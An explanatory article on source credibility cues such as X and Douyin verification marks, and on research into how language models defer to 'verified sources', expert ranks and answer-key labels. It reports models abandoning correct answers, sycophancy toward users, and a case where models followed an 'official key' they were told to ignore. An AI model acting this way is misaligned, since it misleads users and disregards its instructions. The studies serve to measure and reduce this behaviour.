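# Source credibility cues in language models: verified, enterprise and unverified accounts

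## What a verified account proves, and how a model sees it

A source cue is information about who made a claim, such as a doctor's title after a name or the coloured tick that a social media platform puts beside an account. People have long relied on such cues when they cannot check a claim themselves. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now receive the same cues, because people ask them whether a post or a video is true, or have them answer questions from web pages that disagree with one another. These claims usually come with a channel name, a verification status or an institution's byline.

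Do models believe verified accounts, companies and official bodies more than unverified individuals, and would they be wrong to? Both questions depend on what the label on an account proves. Labels that look similar can mean different things. Some indicate the status of a company or a ministry, while the best-known tick now indicates a paid subscription.

### Authenticity and credibility

A verification mark concerns an account's authenticity, meaning whether it belongs to the person or organisation it names. Credibility is a separate matter of whether the account's posts deserve belief. A finance minister can post a false unemployment figure from an authentic account, and a true warning about a drug can come from an anonymous nurse. In *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?*, Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues (2019) call it a logical fallacy to equate credibility with authenticity.

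Authenticity can still help a person judge a claim. A reader who knows that an account belongs to the national weather service can judge its posts by what they know about the service's forecasts. Without verification, anyone could be using the name. The badge lets a reader connect a post to the account holder's reputation, which helps only if the account holder has a good reputation.

Twitter's early verification badge marked prominence as well as identity. The scheme, which Fortune (2022) dates to 2009, aimed to confirm that high-profile accounts were who they said they were, but Twitter gave the badge only to accounts it judged to be of public interest. According to *What sets Verified Users apart?* (Paul, Khattar and colleagues, 2019), users came to conflate authenticity with credibility because the badge was rare and easy to see. In 2017 critics attacked Twitter for verifying political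 extremists, objecting to the status the badge gave them, since nobody doubted who they were. Twitter conceded that the public read the badge as an endorsement and suspended requests for verification.

Accounts with the old verified badge also differed from unverified accounts in other ways. Paul and colleagues collected 231,235 verified English-language accounts and 175,930 unverified ones matched by follower count, then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart from profile data and a year of tweets. The area under the curve, a measure on which 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation, exceeded 99%. Membership of many public lists, a neutral tone and an authoritative writing style were among the best predictors of verification, so an account's writing partly indicated its status even without the badge.

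### What the marks certify on Douyin and X

Douyin, the Chinese short-video platform run by the company behind TikTok, uses colours to distinguish types of account holder. *Probing Multimodal Large Language Models on Cognitive Biases in Chinese Short-Video Misinformation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes three marks, for individuals, enterprises and organisations. X (formerly Twitter) also has three marks but assigns them by different criteria.

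| Platform | Mark | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Douyin | Yellow (individual) | Public figures, experts in a field, influential creators |
| Douyin | Blue (enterprise) | Companies and brands |
| Douyin | Red (organisation) | Government agencies, state-affiliated media, non-profits |
| X | Blue | Any person or organisation with an active Premium subscription that meets X's eligibility rules |
| X | Gold | Organisations with a paid Premium Business subscription |
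| X | Grey | Governments, multilateral bodies and their officials |

A blue tick thus points to a company on Douyin and to a subscription on X. The Douyin marks classify the account holder, not the videos. Yellow covers both cardiologists and popular entertainers, and red covers both food safety agencies and state broadcasters. Vaidya and colleagues cite earlier work by the communication researcher David Berlo, who found that a source's effect on its audience depends partly on how qualified the source seems and partly on whether the audience suspects an agenda. An enterprise mark can suggest both expertise and an agenda, since a cookware maker probably knows more than most people about non-stick coatings but also sells them.

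In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought X, the company announced that anyone could have the blue tick for $7.99 a month. On 1 April 2023 it began winding down the old scheme, and accounts that had qualified as "active, notable, and authentic" lost the tick unless they subscribed. X now states on its help page that the tick "does not mean that the account has been ID verified". A subscriber must have a display name, a profile photo, recent activity and a confirmed phone number, and X checks for signs of deception, spam or a recent change of name. These conditions probably keep out some throwaway accounts, but they do not establish who the holder is. Subscribers can opt for a separate identity check.

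Gold and grey marks provide more information about the holder. X describes gold as the sign of an official organisation account, and businesses, non-profits and political parties can buy the underlying subscription, subject to approval. The cheaper tier costs $200 a month, according to MediaPost's *X Splits Professional Subscription Offerings For Businesses, Organizations*. X's *About grey checkmark* lists heads of state and cabinet ministers among those who qualify for grey. An organisation can also pass on some of its standing to its affiliates, because X shows a small copy of the organisation's profile picture beside their accounts.

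Samyn and Rossetti (2026) point out in *Renting credibility*, a paper for the European consumer organisation BEUC, that X changed the meaning of the blue tick but kept its appearance. A similar problem arises with language models because developers train them on text from many years. "Verified on Twitter" may refer in one document to a journalist whose identity the company had confirmed, and in another to somebody who paid for a month's subscription.

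### The European Commission's decision on the blue tick

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. This was the first finding of non-compliance under that law. The fine covered three breaches, and EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* attributes €45 million of it to the blue tick. The other two breaches concerned X's advertising archive and researchers' access to its public data.

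In *La Commissione infligge ammende per un importo di 120 milioni di EUR* (2025), the Italian version of its press release, the European Commission objected that X called accounts "verified" without meaningfully checking who was behind them. Anyone could pay for the status. Users therefore found it hard to judge whether accounts and content were authentic, which exposed them to impersonation fraud and other scams. The law forbids a platform to claim falsely that it has verified its users, but it does not require verification, and the Commission did not order X to verify anyone.

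Bloomberg's *Musk's X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026) reported that X offered remedies for the tick in March 2026. In the European Economic Area, X now calls tick holders "Premium" users instead of "verified" ones, and describes the rest as "business as usual". The action plan that the Commission accepted in July 2026 covers the advertising archive and data access, but not the tick (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

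In February 2026, X and Musk asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The US government applied in September to join the case on their side. It objects to the Commission's jurisdiction over American companies and its treatment of Musk as personally liable (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). A court could settle both questions without deciding what a blue tick conveys. The Commission replied the next day that it was ready to defend its position in court (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

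### How people respond to a badge

The Commission assumes that users infer something from the tick, but experiments on whether a badge makes people believe a post gave a more surprising result. Vaidya and colleagues ran two of them on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, with 748 American adults in 2017 and 2,041 in 2018. In the larger experiment, each participant saw one of seven invented tweets. Two were restaurant reviews, one good and one bad, and a third warned about bacteria in soda fountains. Two reported a link between coffee and heart disease, under the name Mark Shields with or without "MD". The last two predicted higher grocery bills because of cattle disease, one under the name of a grocers' association and the other under "The Grocery Couple". Each tweet appeared with Twitter's tick, with the written words "Verified account", or with neither.

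The researchers asked participants how likely they were to share the tweet and whether it made them more or less likely to, for example, eat at the restaurant or change their coffee drinking. They didn't ask directly whether participants believed the tweet, because that might have prompted the answer people thought was expected. They asked about the badge only after these questions.

The badge made almost no difference. Of those who saw the tick, 53.1% said they were more likely to act on the tweet, against 53.8% of those who saw the written label and 51.2% of those who saw neither. In a regression that controlled for the tweet's content, both forms of the badge had an odds ratio of 1.07, where 1 means no effect, and neither result was statistically significant. The content itself mattered a great deal. The medical title had no significant effect, and neither did whether the tweet came from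 the association or the couple, which was the experiment's closest comparison between an organisation account and an individual one.

When participants explained their answers in their own words, 1.4% mentioned the badge. After the researchers showed them two versions of the tweet and asked which one they had seen, 45.4% mentioned it, and more than a third of those who had said the badge had no effect on them now reported some effect. The researchers suspect that part of this shift came from people guessing the purpose of the study. In an earlier survey by Morris and colleagues, which asked people directly what they look for in a tweet, respondents said the verification seal mattered a lot. What people say about badges may therefore not match the badges' actual effect on them. There is no reason to assume that models explain their own reasons more reliably, so an experiment that adds or removes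 the cue is better evidence than asking a model about it.

The null result does not rule out a modest effect. The sample gave the researchers a 78% chance of detecting a small effect, and the confidence interval for the tick runs from 0.88 to 1.31. Only 57.1% of participants could later recall whether their tweet had carried a badge, although those who noticed it responded no differently from those who missed it. A more important limit for comparisons with models is that every account was fictitious. "Science Facts" had no reputation, so the experiments cannot show how people respond to a tick beside a name they know. The experiments also used the old badge, which Twitter awarded but did not sell.

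### How a cue reaches a model

The tick that people see on an X account reaches a model only if the software around the model passes that information on, which it can do in quite different forms.

The simplest cue is a channel name in the text of the prompt, such as "Posted by: Provincial Health Commission". The model has to infer authority from words the account holder chose. Huang and colleagues tested the influence of a video's source this way. They put the channel's name alongside a written version of the claim, then compared results by the kind of mark each channel held on Douyin. Their figures for enterprise accounts therefore describe how models respond to the names of such channels and the claims they make, not to the blue badge itself.

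A metadata field is more explicit. A developer who pulls posts from a platform might give the model a record containing "verified: true" or "account type: enterprise". This cue comes from the platform rather than the account holder. But the value "true" doesn't show whether somebody checked a passport or charged a credit card, and the answer may depend on the year the developer collected the post.

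A badge can also appear as a picture, in a screenshot of a post. A model that accepts images then has to detect a mark a few pixels wide, tell gold from yellow, and connect the colour with the right platform's rules. If the model ignores the badge, it may have failed to detect it rather than detected it and given it no weight. For video, Huang and colleagues gave models one frame for every two seconds, up to 32 frames, taken from downloaded files. Downloaded videos generally lack the app's interface, where the badge appears.

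Models also see bylines in retrieved pages, because many chatbots search the web and paste what they find into the prompt before answering. The name of a hospital or newspaper then appears among several thousand words, near a web address and often alongside other pages that make the opposite claim. A web address is fairly hard to counterfeit, but anyone can type "Reviewed by the Department of Cardiology" at the top of a page.

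Testing one form of a verification cue doesn't show how a model responds to the others. Form affected what even human participants noticed in Vaidya and colleagues' study, where 63% of those who saw the words "Verified account" recalled them correctly, compared with 52.9% of those who saw the tick. A model might respond strongly to "verified: true" and not at all to a tick in a screenshot, and both results would be correct for their own set-up.

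Real accounts are hard to compare because they differ in more than the credibility cue. Companies and ministries write differently from private individuals and choose different subjects. If a model treats their posts as true more often, the cause may be the name, the polished prose, or claims that are easier to check. A test can isolate the effect of the source by keeping the post word for word the same and changing only who it is attributed to.

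### How much a badge should move a belief

Suppose such a test finds that a badge raises a model's confidence in a claim. Whether that is a fault depends on how much the badge tells about truth, and probability theory supplies a measure. It works with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds, before anyone looks at the badge, that a claim is true. The posterior odds are the same odds after someone has looked. The likelihood ratio is the share of true claims that carry the badge divided by the share of false claims that carry it.

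On a hypothetical platform, 30% of true posts and 10% of false posts carry a badge. The likelihood ratio is 30 divided by 10, or 3. If half of all posts are true, the prior odds are 1 to 1, and a badge raises them to 3 to 1, a 75% probability that the post is true. Counting posts gives the same answer. Of 1,000 posts, 500 are true and 150 of those carry a badge, while 50 of the 500 false ones do, so 150 of the 200 posts with a badge are true.

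A missing badge is evidence as well, though weaker. It accompanies 70% of true posts and 90% of false ones, a ratio of about 0.78. How far either should move a belief depends on where the belief stood:

| Probability before seeing the account | With a badge | Without a badge |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 43% | 16% |
| 50% | 75% | 44% |
| 90% | 96% | 88% |

On this platform, a model that stays at 50% after seeing the badge is failing to use the information it provides. A model that jumps from 50% to 95% is treating the badge as if its likelihood ratio were 19. The top row matters most for misinformation, because when the content alone makes a claim almost certainly false, a badge of this strength should barely raise the claim's probability. A model that then rates the claim as probably true is making a serious error.

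The ratio also changes when the platform changes its rules for granting the badge. If it starts selling the badge, and people who write false posts buy it until 30% of those posts carry it too, the ratio falls to 1 and the badge should not affect whether anyone believes a post. At 45%, the ratio falls to two thirds and the badge becomes a reason to doubt the post. Someone has to measure the ratio by counting true and false posts with and without the badge, because a help page can't supply it. The result may vary by subject, since a company's account is probably a better guide to its opening hours than to the safety of its products.

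Multiplying by the ratio of 3 is right only if the prior does not already include the evidence the badge provides. Verified accounts on the old Twitter tended to write in an authoritative style, so a model that has already raised its estimate because a post sounds authoritative would count some of the same evidence twice if it then applied the full ratio for the badge. Instead, the model should use a ratio that measures how much more often the badge appears on true posts than on false ones among posts written in a similar style. That ratio may be much smaller than 3.

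## The view that deference to authority is a fault

A label deserves weight only to the extent that it appears more often on true claims than on false ones. Several groups of researchers hold that models follow labels that are far too easy to fake to meet that standard. Anyone can type the word "verified", including someone spreading a falsehood, so the word alone is hardly evidence for the claim beside it. If it makes a model drop a correct answer, the model has relied on the source's supposed standing instead of evidence, a tendency these researchers call authority bias.

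*BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for detecting bias triggers in news, illustrates authority bias with two examples. In one, a leading nutrition expert warns, without offering data, that a new formula could be devastating for children. In the other, the same expert reports a 12% rise in adverse outcomes from a study she led. Only the first counts as authority bias, because the credential substitutes for evidence. *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026) goes further and lists credentials, affiliations and cited sources among cues with no evidential weight. That is too sweeping, since a doctor is more likely than a stranger to be right about a drug. Treating deference as a fault is easier to defend when nobody can tell who the source is and the model already knows the answer.

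A model that is 95% sure of one of two answers should switch to the other only if the label's likelihood ratio in favor of that answer is above 19, and a label that anyone can type is very unlikely to be that informative.

### Right answers that a "verified source" overturns

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, measured how often a word like "verified" overturns a model's correct answer. They gave eight models trivia questions with two possible answers, each in three forms. The neutral form contained only the question and the options. The second added the note "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by the correct option, and the third added the same note with the wrong option. The models replied in a short sentence because the researchers worried that a model might recognise a multiple-choice test and behave differently.

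The main measure is the matched flip, a question that a model answers correctly in its neutral form but incorrectly when the source endorses a wrong option. This excludes questions the model would have got wrong anyway. Qwen3.5-27B correctly named Uranus as the planet with a moon called Ophelia, but when the note gave Saturn as the answer, it replied "Ophelia is a moon of Saturn" with no sign of doubt. OLMo-3.1-32B changed its answer for the number of human ribs from 24 to 22.

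When shown a note that gave an answer but no reason and named no organisation, seven of the eight models changed their answers on 45 to 88% of the questions they had answered correctly. Gemini-3.1-Pro did so on only 0.6%, so this behaviour is not inevitable.

Kumar and Chopra tested whether any note naming the wrong answer would have had this effect by varying the wording for the five models whose weights can be downloaded. The mildest version was "One source suggests the answer might be X, not Y", and the strongest cited the verified source. In all five models the mildest wording caused the fewest flips and the strongest caused the most, although the wordings in between did not always fall in order. Some of the rise may come from the more certain tone, because "might be" also became "it is". The results for Gemma-4-26B suggest that tone mattered less than the source. Its rate of wrong answers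 was about 13% with hedged wording, 21% with assertive wording and 66% with even a weak mention of a verified source.

The position of the endorsement also matters. On one set of questions, four of the open models gave the wrong answer 83 to 98% of the time when the endorsement came as a note, and 41 to 70% of the time when it came inside a block formatted as a retrieved document. The document format is closer to how a chatbot receives a byline on a web page, though the experiment involved no live search.

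### What a count of flips leaves out

A matched flip can occur only when the source is wrong, so the flip rate cannot show whether models give sources too much weight overall. Suppose a model working alone answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a source answers 950 correctly, with its errors spread evenly. If the model always follows the source, it corrects 190 of its own 200 errors and abandons 40 right answers, so it ends up with 950 correct. A test of matched flips would cover only those 40 questions and give a flip rate of 100%. The flip rate would also be 100% if the source were right only 600 times, though the model would then correct 120 errors and abandon 320 right answers.

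Researchers studying how models respond to user pressure have encountered the same problem. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) observes that such studies mostly count abandoned correct answers, and adds a rate of successful corrections. Huang and Zhang (2026) likewise object in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that a single flip rate does not distinguish corrections from capitulations.

Kumar and Chopra accept much of this. They write that models should not be made to ignore outside information, since a reliable source can correct an error or supply a fact missing from a model's training. They present the matched flip as a measure of one narrow failure. For a fuller test, they propose keeping the claim in a tool's response fixed while varying its attribution, and separately varying whether the claim is true. Researchers would then score how well models reject false claims and how well they use correct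 evidence.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that whether a change of answer is a mistake depends on the support available at the time, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and a model cannot know in advance when it does. By this standard, Qwen3.5 made a mistake when it gave up Uranus as its answer about Ophelia on the word of an unnamed source, and it would have been a mistake even if the source had been right.

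The severity of that mistake depends on how sure the model was beforehand, which a flip does not show. OLMo-3.1 got 53% of the neutral questions wrong even though each offered only two options, so many of its right answers may have been guesses, and giving up a guess because of a hint does little harm. The evidence against Grok-4.20 is much stronger, because it got only 9% of the neutral questions wrong yet abandoned 88% of its correct answers.

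The required format also left models little room for a more measured response, because they had to name one of two answers in a short sentence. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) examined models that could report their confidence, ask for another search or decline to reach a verdict. When the researchers swapped the trust labels so that a source seemed less reliable, the models almost always became less confident and searched more. In one of them, 78% of the changed verdicts were moves into or out of abstention.

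### Four ranks of expertise

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested right endorsements as well as wrong ones, so the objection about one-sided counting applies only partly to their work. They gave eleven open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine. Each question came in nine versions. One had no endorsement, four had a person endorse the right answer, and four had a person endorse a wrong one. The four people in each set differed in rank, which in medicine ran from first-year student through third-year student and chief resident to board-certified physician. Each endorsement was a single line giving only the person's rank and preferred answer.

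Higher ranks generally had more influence, whether the answer was right or wrong. The clearest case is an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which correctly answered 54.3% of the questions in the medical set MedQA without help. A physician's right answer raised its accuracy by 38.1 percentage points, and a physician's wrong answer lowered it by 35.6. A first-year student's wrong answer lowered it by only 1.9 points. The student's right answer lowered it by more, 12.7 points, so a low rank seems to have counted against an answer.

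These figures allow a rough estimate of whether deferring to the physician improves accuracy. If physicians endorsed the right answer with probability *p*, regardless of how hard the question was, the average change in accuracy would be 38.1*p* − 35.6(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* exceeds about 48%. Real physicians would probably exceed that on medical exam questions, in which case deferring to them makes the model more accurate. But the model's only evidence of expertise is the word "physician", so an impostor would have the same influence.

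The researchers also report that models became more confident in their errors when a high-ranking source endorsed a wrong answer. They measured confidence by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over several options and low when it concentrates on one. A physician's wrong answer lowered DeepSeek-R1's entropy on MedQA by 0.261, whereas a first-year student's wrong answer raised it by 0.131. This evidence is indirect, because the average includes questions on which the model kept the right answer. A physician's right answer lowered entropy by 0.621, more than twice as much, so the model's own knowledge still had some effect. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, by contrast, became less certain on the mathematics questions even when a professor endorsed the wrong option.

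Mammen and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length are as susceptible as other models. Their method cannot really establish this, because they read each answer from the probabilities of the option letters without letting the model write anything first. Phi-4, which lacks such training, scored 18.1% on the mathematics questions before any endorsement, no better than guessing.

Two of the same researchers did look at written reasoning in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026), which used the same medical ranks with three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. On questions the models had answered correctly, a physician's wrong hint reduced accuracy to between 15% and 34%. In one example, a diabetic patient had gone three days without insulin. Gemma-2-9B reasoned that the patient's urine would be low in bicarbonate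 and, without a hint, chose the matching option. When a physician endorsed an option in which bicarbonate is high, the model repeated its reasoning but chose the physician's option, which contradicted it. A model sensibly deferring to the physician would have revised its reasoning or at least mentioned the conflict.

### Authority cues inside images

*GradeTrap* (Dessai, 2026) tested source labels in images, using Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each image showed a worksheet with a question, a student's answer and a card giving a different answer. The student's answer was always the one the model had given in at least four of five neutral trials. Only the card's heading varied, either reading "Alternative answer" or attributing the card's answer to a peer review, a teacher review or an official answer key.

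On the 45 questions where all three models had a stable preference, they chose the answer on the card 5.4% of the time under the plain heading. A peer review heading raised this by 1.7 percentage points, which could be chance. A teacher review heading raised it by 6.9 points and an official key heading by 19.5, even though the prompt told the models to ignore all such annotations. The answer, its position and its styling stayed the same, so the heading alone must account for the difference.

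The questions were invented dilemmas with two defensible answers each, so the result measures switching between answers rather than error. A model might also reasonably use an answer key to settle a question that has no single correct answer, since the key records what the examiner will accept. However, the models were told to disregard the key and still gave its answer in about a quarter of trials, which counts against them.

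### Deferring to a source and agreeing with a user

Sycophancy is AI researchers' term for a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to, and developers train models to resist it. If deference to sources were the same fault, that training should reduce it too.

Kumar and Chopra attributed the same wrong answer either to the verified source or to a user who wrote "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is" X. In GPT-5.4, the source raised the share of wrong answers by 34.5 percentage points, while the user lowered it by 3.1. In Grok-4.20, the figures were 79.6 and 0.8. The gap was smaller in Qwen3.5, where the user's effect was 85% as large as the source's, and in OLMo-3.1, where it was 75% as large. OLMo-2-32B responded about equally to both, and Gemini-3.1-Pro responded to neither.

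The two prompts differed in wording and order as well as speaker. The user's claim was hedged with "pretty sure", which may have weakened it. It also came after the question, while the source's note came before it. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), moving an authority's claim from the beginning of a prompt to the end made all five tested models more likely to follow it. If the same holds here, the later position strengthened the user's claim, and the real gap is wider than the measured one.

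Newer models also favour sources over users. Shapira and colleagues tested the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6 and the Opus and Sonnet versions of Claude 5. In each prompt, the user endorsed one wrong answer and a more credible source, such as a professor, endorsed another. When the models changed their answers, they switched to the source's answer more often than to the user's.

A title has less effect when users claim it for themselves. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that seven small models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average. Whether users called themselves beginners or professors changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. One of the seven was Llama-3.1-8B, which Joswin and colleagues found to be highly sensitive to a third party's rank. The two studies used different questions and wording, so this comparison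 is only suggestive.

### How researchers find and remove a direction

Behaviour alone cannot show whether the two kinds of deference have the same cause inside a model, so Kumar and Chopra looked for the cause in the model's activations. As a model processes text, it keeps a list of thousands of numbers for each word or part of a word, and each of its layers updates the list in turn. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space.

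To find the direction that corresponds to a source's endorsement, the researchers did the following:

1. They ran many questions through the model in neutral form, recorded the activations at one layer and one position in the text, and averaged them.
2. They repeated this with the same questions plus the note in which the verified source endorses the wrong answer.
3. They subtracted the first average from the second. Whatever the individual questions contributed largely cancels out, which leaves the typical shift that the note causes.
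4. They scaled the result to a length of 1.

If μ stands for an average activation, the source direction is

v = (μ_source − μ_neutral) / ‖μ_source − μ_neutral‖

The user direction comes from the same calculation with the user's claim in place of the note. To remove a direction, the researchers intervene while the model processes a new prompt. They calculate how far the current activation *h* extends along *v*, then subtract exactly that much:

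h′ = h − (h · v)v

In two dimensions, let *h* be (5, 5) and *v* be (0.6, 0.8). The product h · v is 3 + 4 = 7, and subtracting 7 times *v* from *h* leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along *v*. The note is still in the prompt, but the later layers receive an activation without the shift that the note usually causes.

The table shows, in percentage points, how removal changed the share of questions on which each model followed the wrong answer. As a control, the researchers removed an "assistant" direction, which separates a model's usual persona from the characters it can play.

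| Model | Direction removed | Source endorses the wrong answer | User endorses the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| | Assistant | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| | Assistant | +0.2 | +1.6 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |
| | Assistant | −0.7 | +2.7 |

Removing the source direction cut agreement with the source by 64 to 78 points, while removing the user direction cut it by at most 11. In GPT-OSS, removing the source direction made the model agree with wrong users slightly more often, so the effect is not a general gain in accuracy. In OLMo-3.1, however, removing the source direction reduced agreement with users at least as much as removing the user direction did, so only the user direction was specific to its own cue.

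Kumar and Chopra picked layers where interventions worked well, which tends to inflate the measured effect. The effect was still large on questions they had not used for fitting, where Qwen3.5's rate of following the wrong source fell from 86.5% to 13.9%.

These differences are surprising because the source and user directions are almost parallel, with a cosine between 0.90 and 0.995 (identical directions have a cosine of 1). The researchers suggest that both directions consist mostly of a shared part, which represents that somebody has endorsed an answer, and a small part that depends on who endorsed it. Removing the user direction from the shift that a source causes would then remove the shared part and leave the small one. The geometry implies that about 41% of the shift's length remains in Qwen3.5 and only about a tenth in GPT-OSS, yet that tenth seems to be enough for GPT-OSS to keep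 following the source almost as often as before. The researchers have not removed the small part on its own, and they offer this account as an interpretation.

### Changing the apparent speaker

Removing a whole direction could disrupt more than the model's response to the speaker, so Kumar and Chopra also built a narrower intervention, the attribution patch. They averaged activations over the words of the cue in 800 prompts of each kind and calculated the shift caused by a source, *s*, and by a user, *u*. The average of the two, *m*, represents what the endorsements have in common. They then took the difference *s* − *u* and subtracted any part of it that lay along *m*:

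d = (s − u) − proj_m(s − u)

The prompt described the speaker as either a verified expert source or the user, then quoted the same claim in both cases. Adding *d* to the activations at this cue should make the model treat a user's claim more like a source's, and subtracting it should do the reverse, without any change to the text. The researchers fixed the layer and the strength of the patch before testing it on 512 new questions.

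Qwen3.5 followed the source 20.1 points more often than the user, OLMo-3.1 34.0 points more often and GPT-OSS 50.0 points more often. Shifting the source's claim towards the user closed 55 to 61% of the gap in each model, and the opposite shift made the models follow the user more. The patch worked about as well with two other wordings and when the cue was moved. In one of those wordings the user also claimed to be an expert, so a difference in claimed expertise probably does not explain the result. The researchers chose the settings in advance, so the patch gives better evidence than the removals did that models respond differently to sources and users.

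OLMo-2 and Gemma-4 did not fit the pattern. In OLMo-2, removing the assistant direction cut agreement with the source by 70.1 points, slightly more than the 65.9 from removing the source direction, so the researchers could not separate the two effects. Gemma-4 changed its answer on 63% of the questions it had answered correctly. Its fitted direction, in this case fitted to right and wrong endorsements together, closely tracked the strength of the endorsement, but removing it barely changed how often the model followed the source.

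Joswin and colleagues had similar trouble with directions averaged over many questions. Adding the shift that a physician's hint caused on a particular question reproduced 63 to 82% of the flips, while adding the average shift reproduced at most 7%. Their models were smaller and their questions were medical, which may be why Kumar and Chopra had more success with averages.

### What the two kinds of deference share

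Deference to sources and agreement with users are also partly linked inside a model. In one experiment, Kumar and Chopra added a direction fitted only to source endorsements while a user repeated a false premise over five rounds. With the direction added, GPT-OSS gave in to the user in 91% of conversations, up from 39%, and Qwen3.5 did so in 63%, up from 45%.

Shapira and colleagues found a similar overlap with a different method. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted answers from a credible source much less often, at 27% against 98%, and in half of these cases the suggested answer was correct and the model's own was wrong.

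They then set 1,000 of the billions of weights in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to zero, choosing weights that supported agreement with mistaken users. The examples they used to choose these weights contained no outside sources. Both models became less sycophantic, and their general abilities stayed largely intact. They also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tools, including when those sources would have corrected a wrong answer.

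## The view that weighing the source is sound reasoning

When Shapira and colleagues edited two small models to resist mistaken users, the models also accepted fewer corrections from experts. This matters to people who think models should respond to source cues. People learn most of what they know from others, and a reader who cannot check a claim can still ask who made it and how often such sources are right. A model that ignored this evidence would make more mistakes.

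Supporters of this view can agree that models sometimes defer to a label when they shouldn't, as Qwen3.5 did when it gave up the answer "Uranus" on the word of an unnamed "verified source". On their account, the model gave the source too much weight, and the remedy is to weigh sources correctly, which seldom means ignoring them. Shapira and colleagues similarly describe sycophancy as a fault in a generally useful process by which models revise their answers when a prompt contains new information.

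### Claims that content alone cannot settle

Source cues are most useful when nothing in a claim reveals whether it is true. In *Detecting Fake News in Short Videos Through Multi-View Aggregation*, Li, Xiong and colleagues describe two news videos that used the same footage of a storm. One correctly presented it as Typhoon Lekima in 2019, and the other falsely captioned it as heavy rain on 6 July 2020. The footage was real and that caption was plausible, so a model that examined only the second video would have little reason to doubt the caption. A model with web access could search for the original, but it might then find pages that disagree and have to decide which to believe.

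Huang and colleagues left claims of this sort out of their study of Chinese short videos. They point out that neither logic nor common sense can refute a report that an earthquake struck the middle of the Pacific yesterday. They chose claims about food, household products and health instead, which a well-informed model can often judge on content. The source should usually count for less with these claims, because the model may already have good reason to believe or doubt them, but it can still matter when the content leaves the model unsure.

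### What the marks were worth in one sample

Huang and colleagues' sample can be used to calculate how much weight the marks on Douyin deserved. It contains 100 true and 100 false videos from Douyin and its rival Kuaishou, and the researchers classified every channel by Douyin's categories. They did not publish the number of true and false videos for each type of account, but the counts below reproduce the average scores they published for how well models judged the videos of each type.

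| Account type | True videos | False videos | Likelihood ratio | Probability of truth if 10% before | Probability of truth if 50% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 18 | 6 | 3.0 | 25% | 75% |
| Individual | 29 | 14 | 2.1 | 19% | 67% |
| Enterprise | 26 | 16 | 1.6 | 15% | 62% |
| Unverified | 27 | 64 | 0.42 | 4% | 30% |

Organisation accounts posted 18% of the true videos and 6% of the false ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. If the content of a claim makes it 10% likely to be true, the prior odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. The organisation's name should therefore raise the probability a model assigns to the claim, but the claim is still probably false. A model that assigned it more than 50% because of the name would be treating the likelihood ratio as greater than 9.

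In this sample the enterprise mark was the least informative of the three. Its ratio is based on only 42 videos, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.8, so the mark may have carried no information. The interval for organisation accounts is wider, from about 1.2 to 7.2, but it stays above 1. The evidence is strongest for unverified accounts, where the interval runs from 0.3 to 0.6, so the lack of a mark was clearly a reason for doubt.

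These differences are large enough to be useful. Someone who called every video from a marked account true and every other video false, without watching any, would classify 137 of the 200 correctly (68.5%), compared with about 100 if they flipped a coin for each.

The ratios describe only this sample, not Douyin as a whole, because the researchers chose the videos by whether they were true or false. For the false half, they found the original videos behind cases that fact-checking channels had debunked. For the true half, they took confirmed claims from Piyao, a centralised Chinese platform for refuting rumours, and looked for educational or promotional videos that matched them. Official bodies probably post many such videos, and fact-checkers may be slower to challenge a ministry than an unknown vlogger. Either tendency would make organisation accounts look more reliable than they are. Because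 half of the videos are true by design, the counts also can't show what share of organisations' posts on Douyin is true.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in FakeSV, a larger collection of real and fake news videos from the same two platforms. Of the publishers of real news, 83.9% were verified, against 29.4% of the publishers of fake news. The ratio is about 2.9, compared with 2.0 in Huang and colleagues' sample when all three marks count as verification. If half the videos were real, trusting only verified publishers would be right about 77% of the time. In Li and colleagues' tests, a classifier built on the early language model BERT reached 76.8% using only the videos' text. FakeSV is also a collected sample, so it cannot give a platform-wide rate either, but it shows how much information a publisher's status can add.

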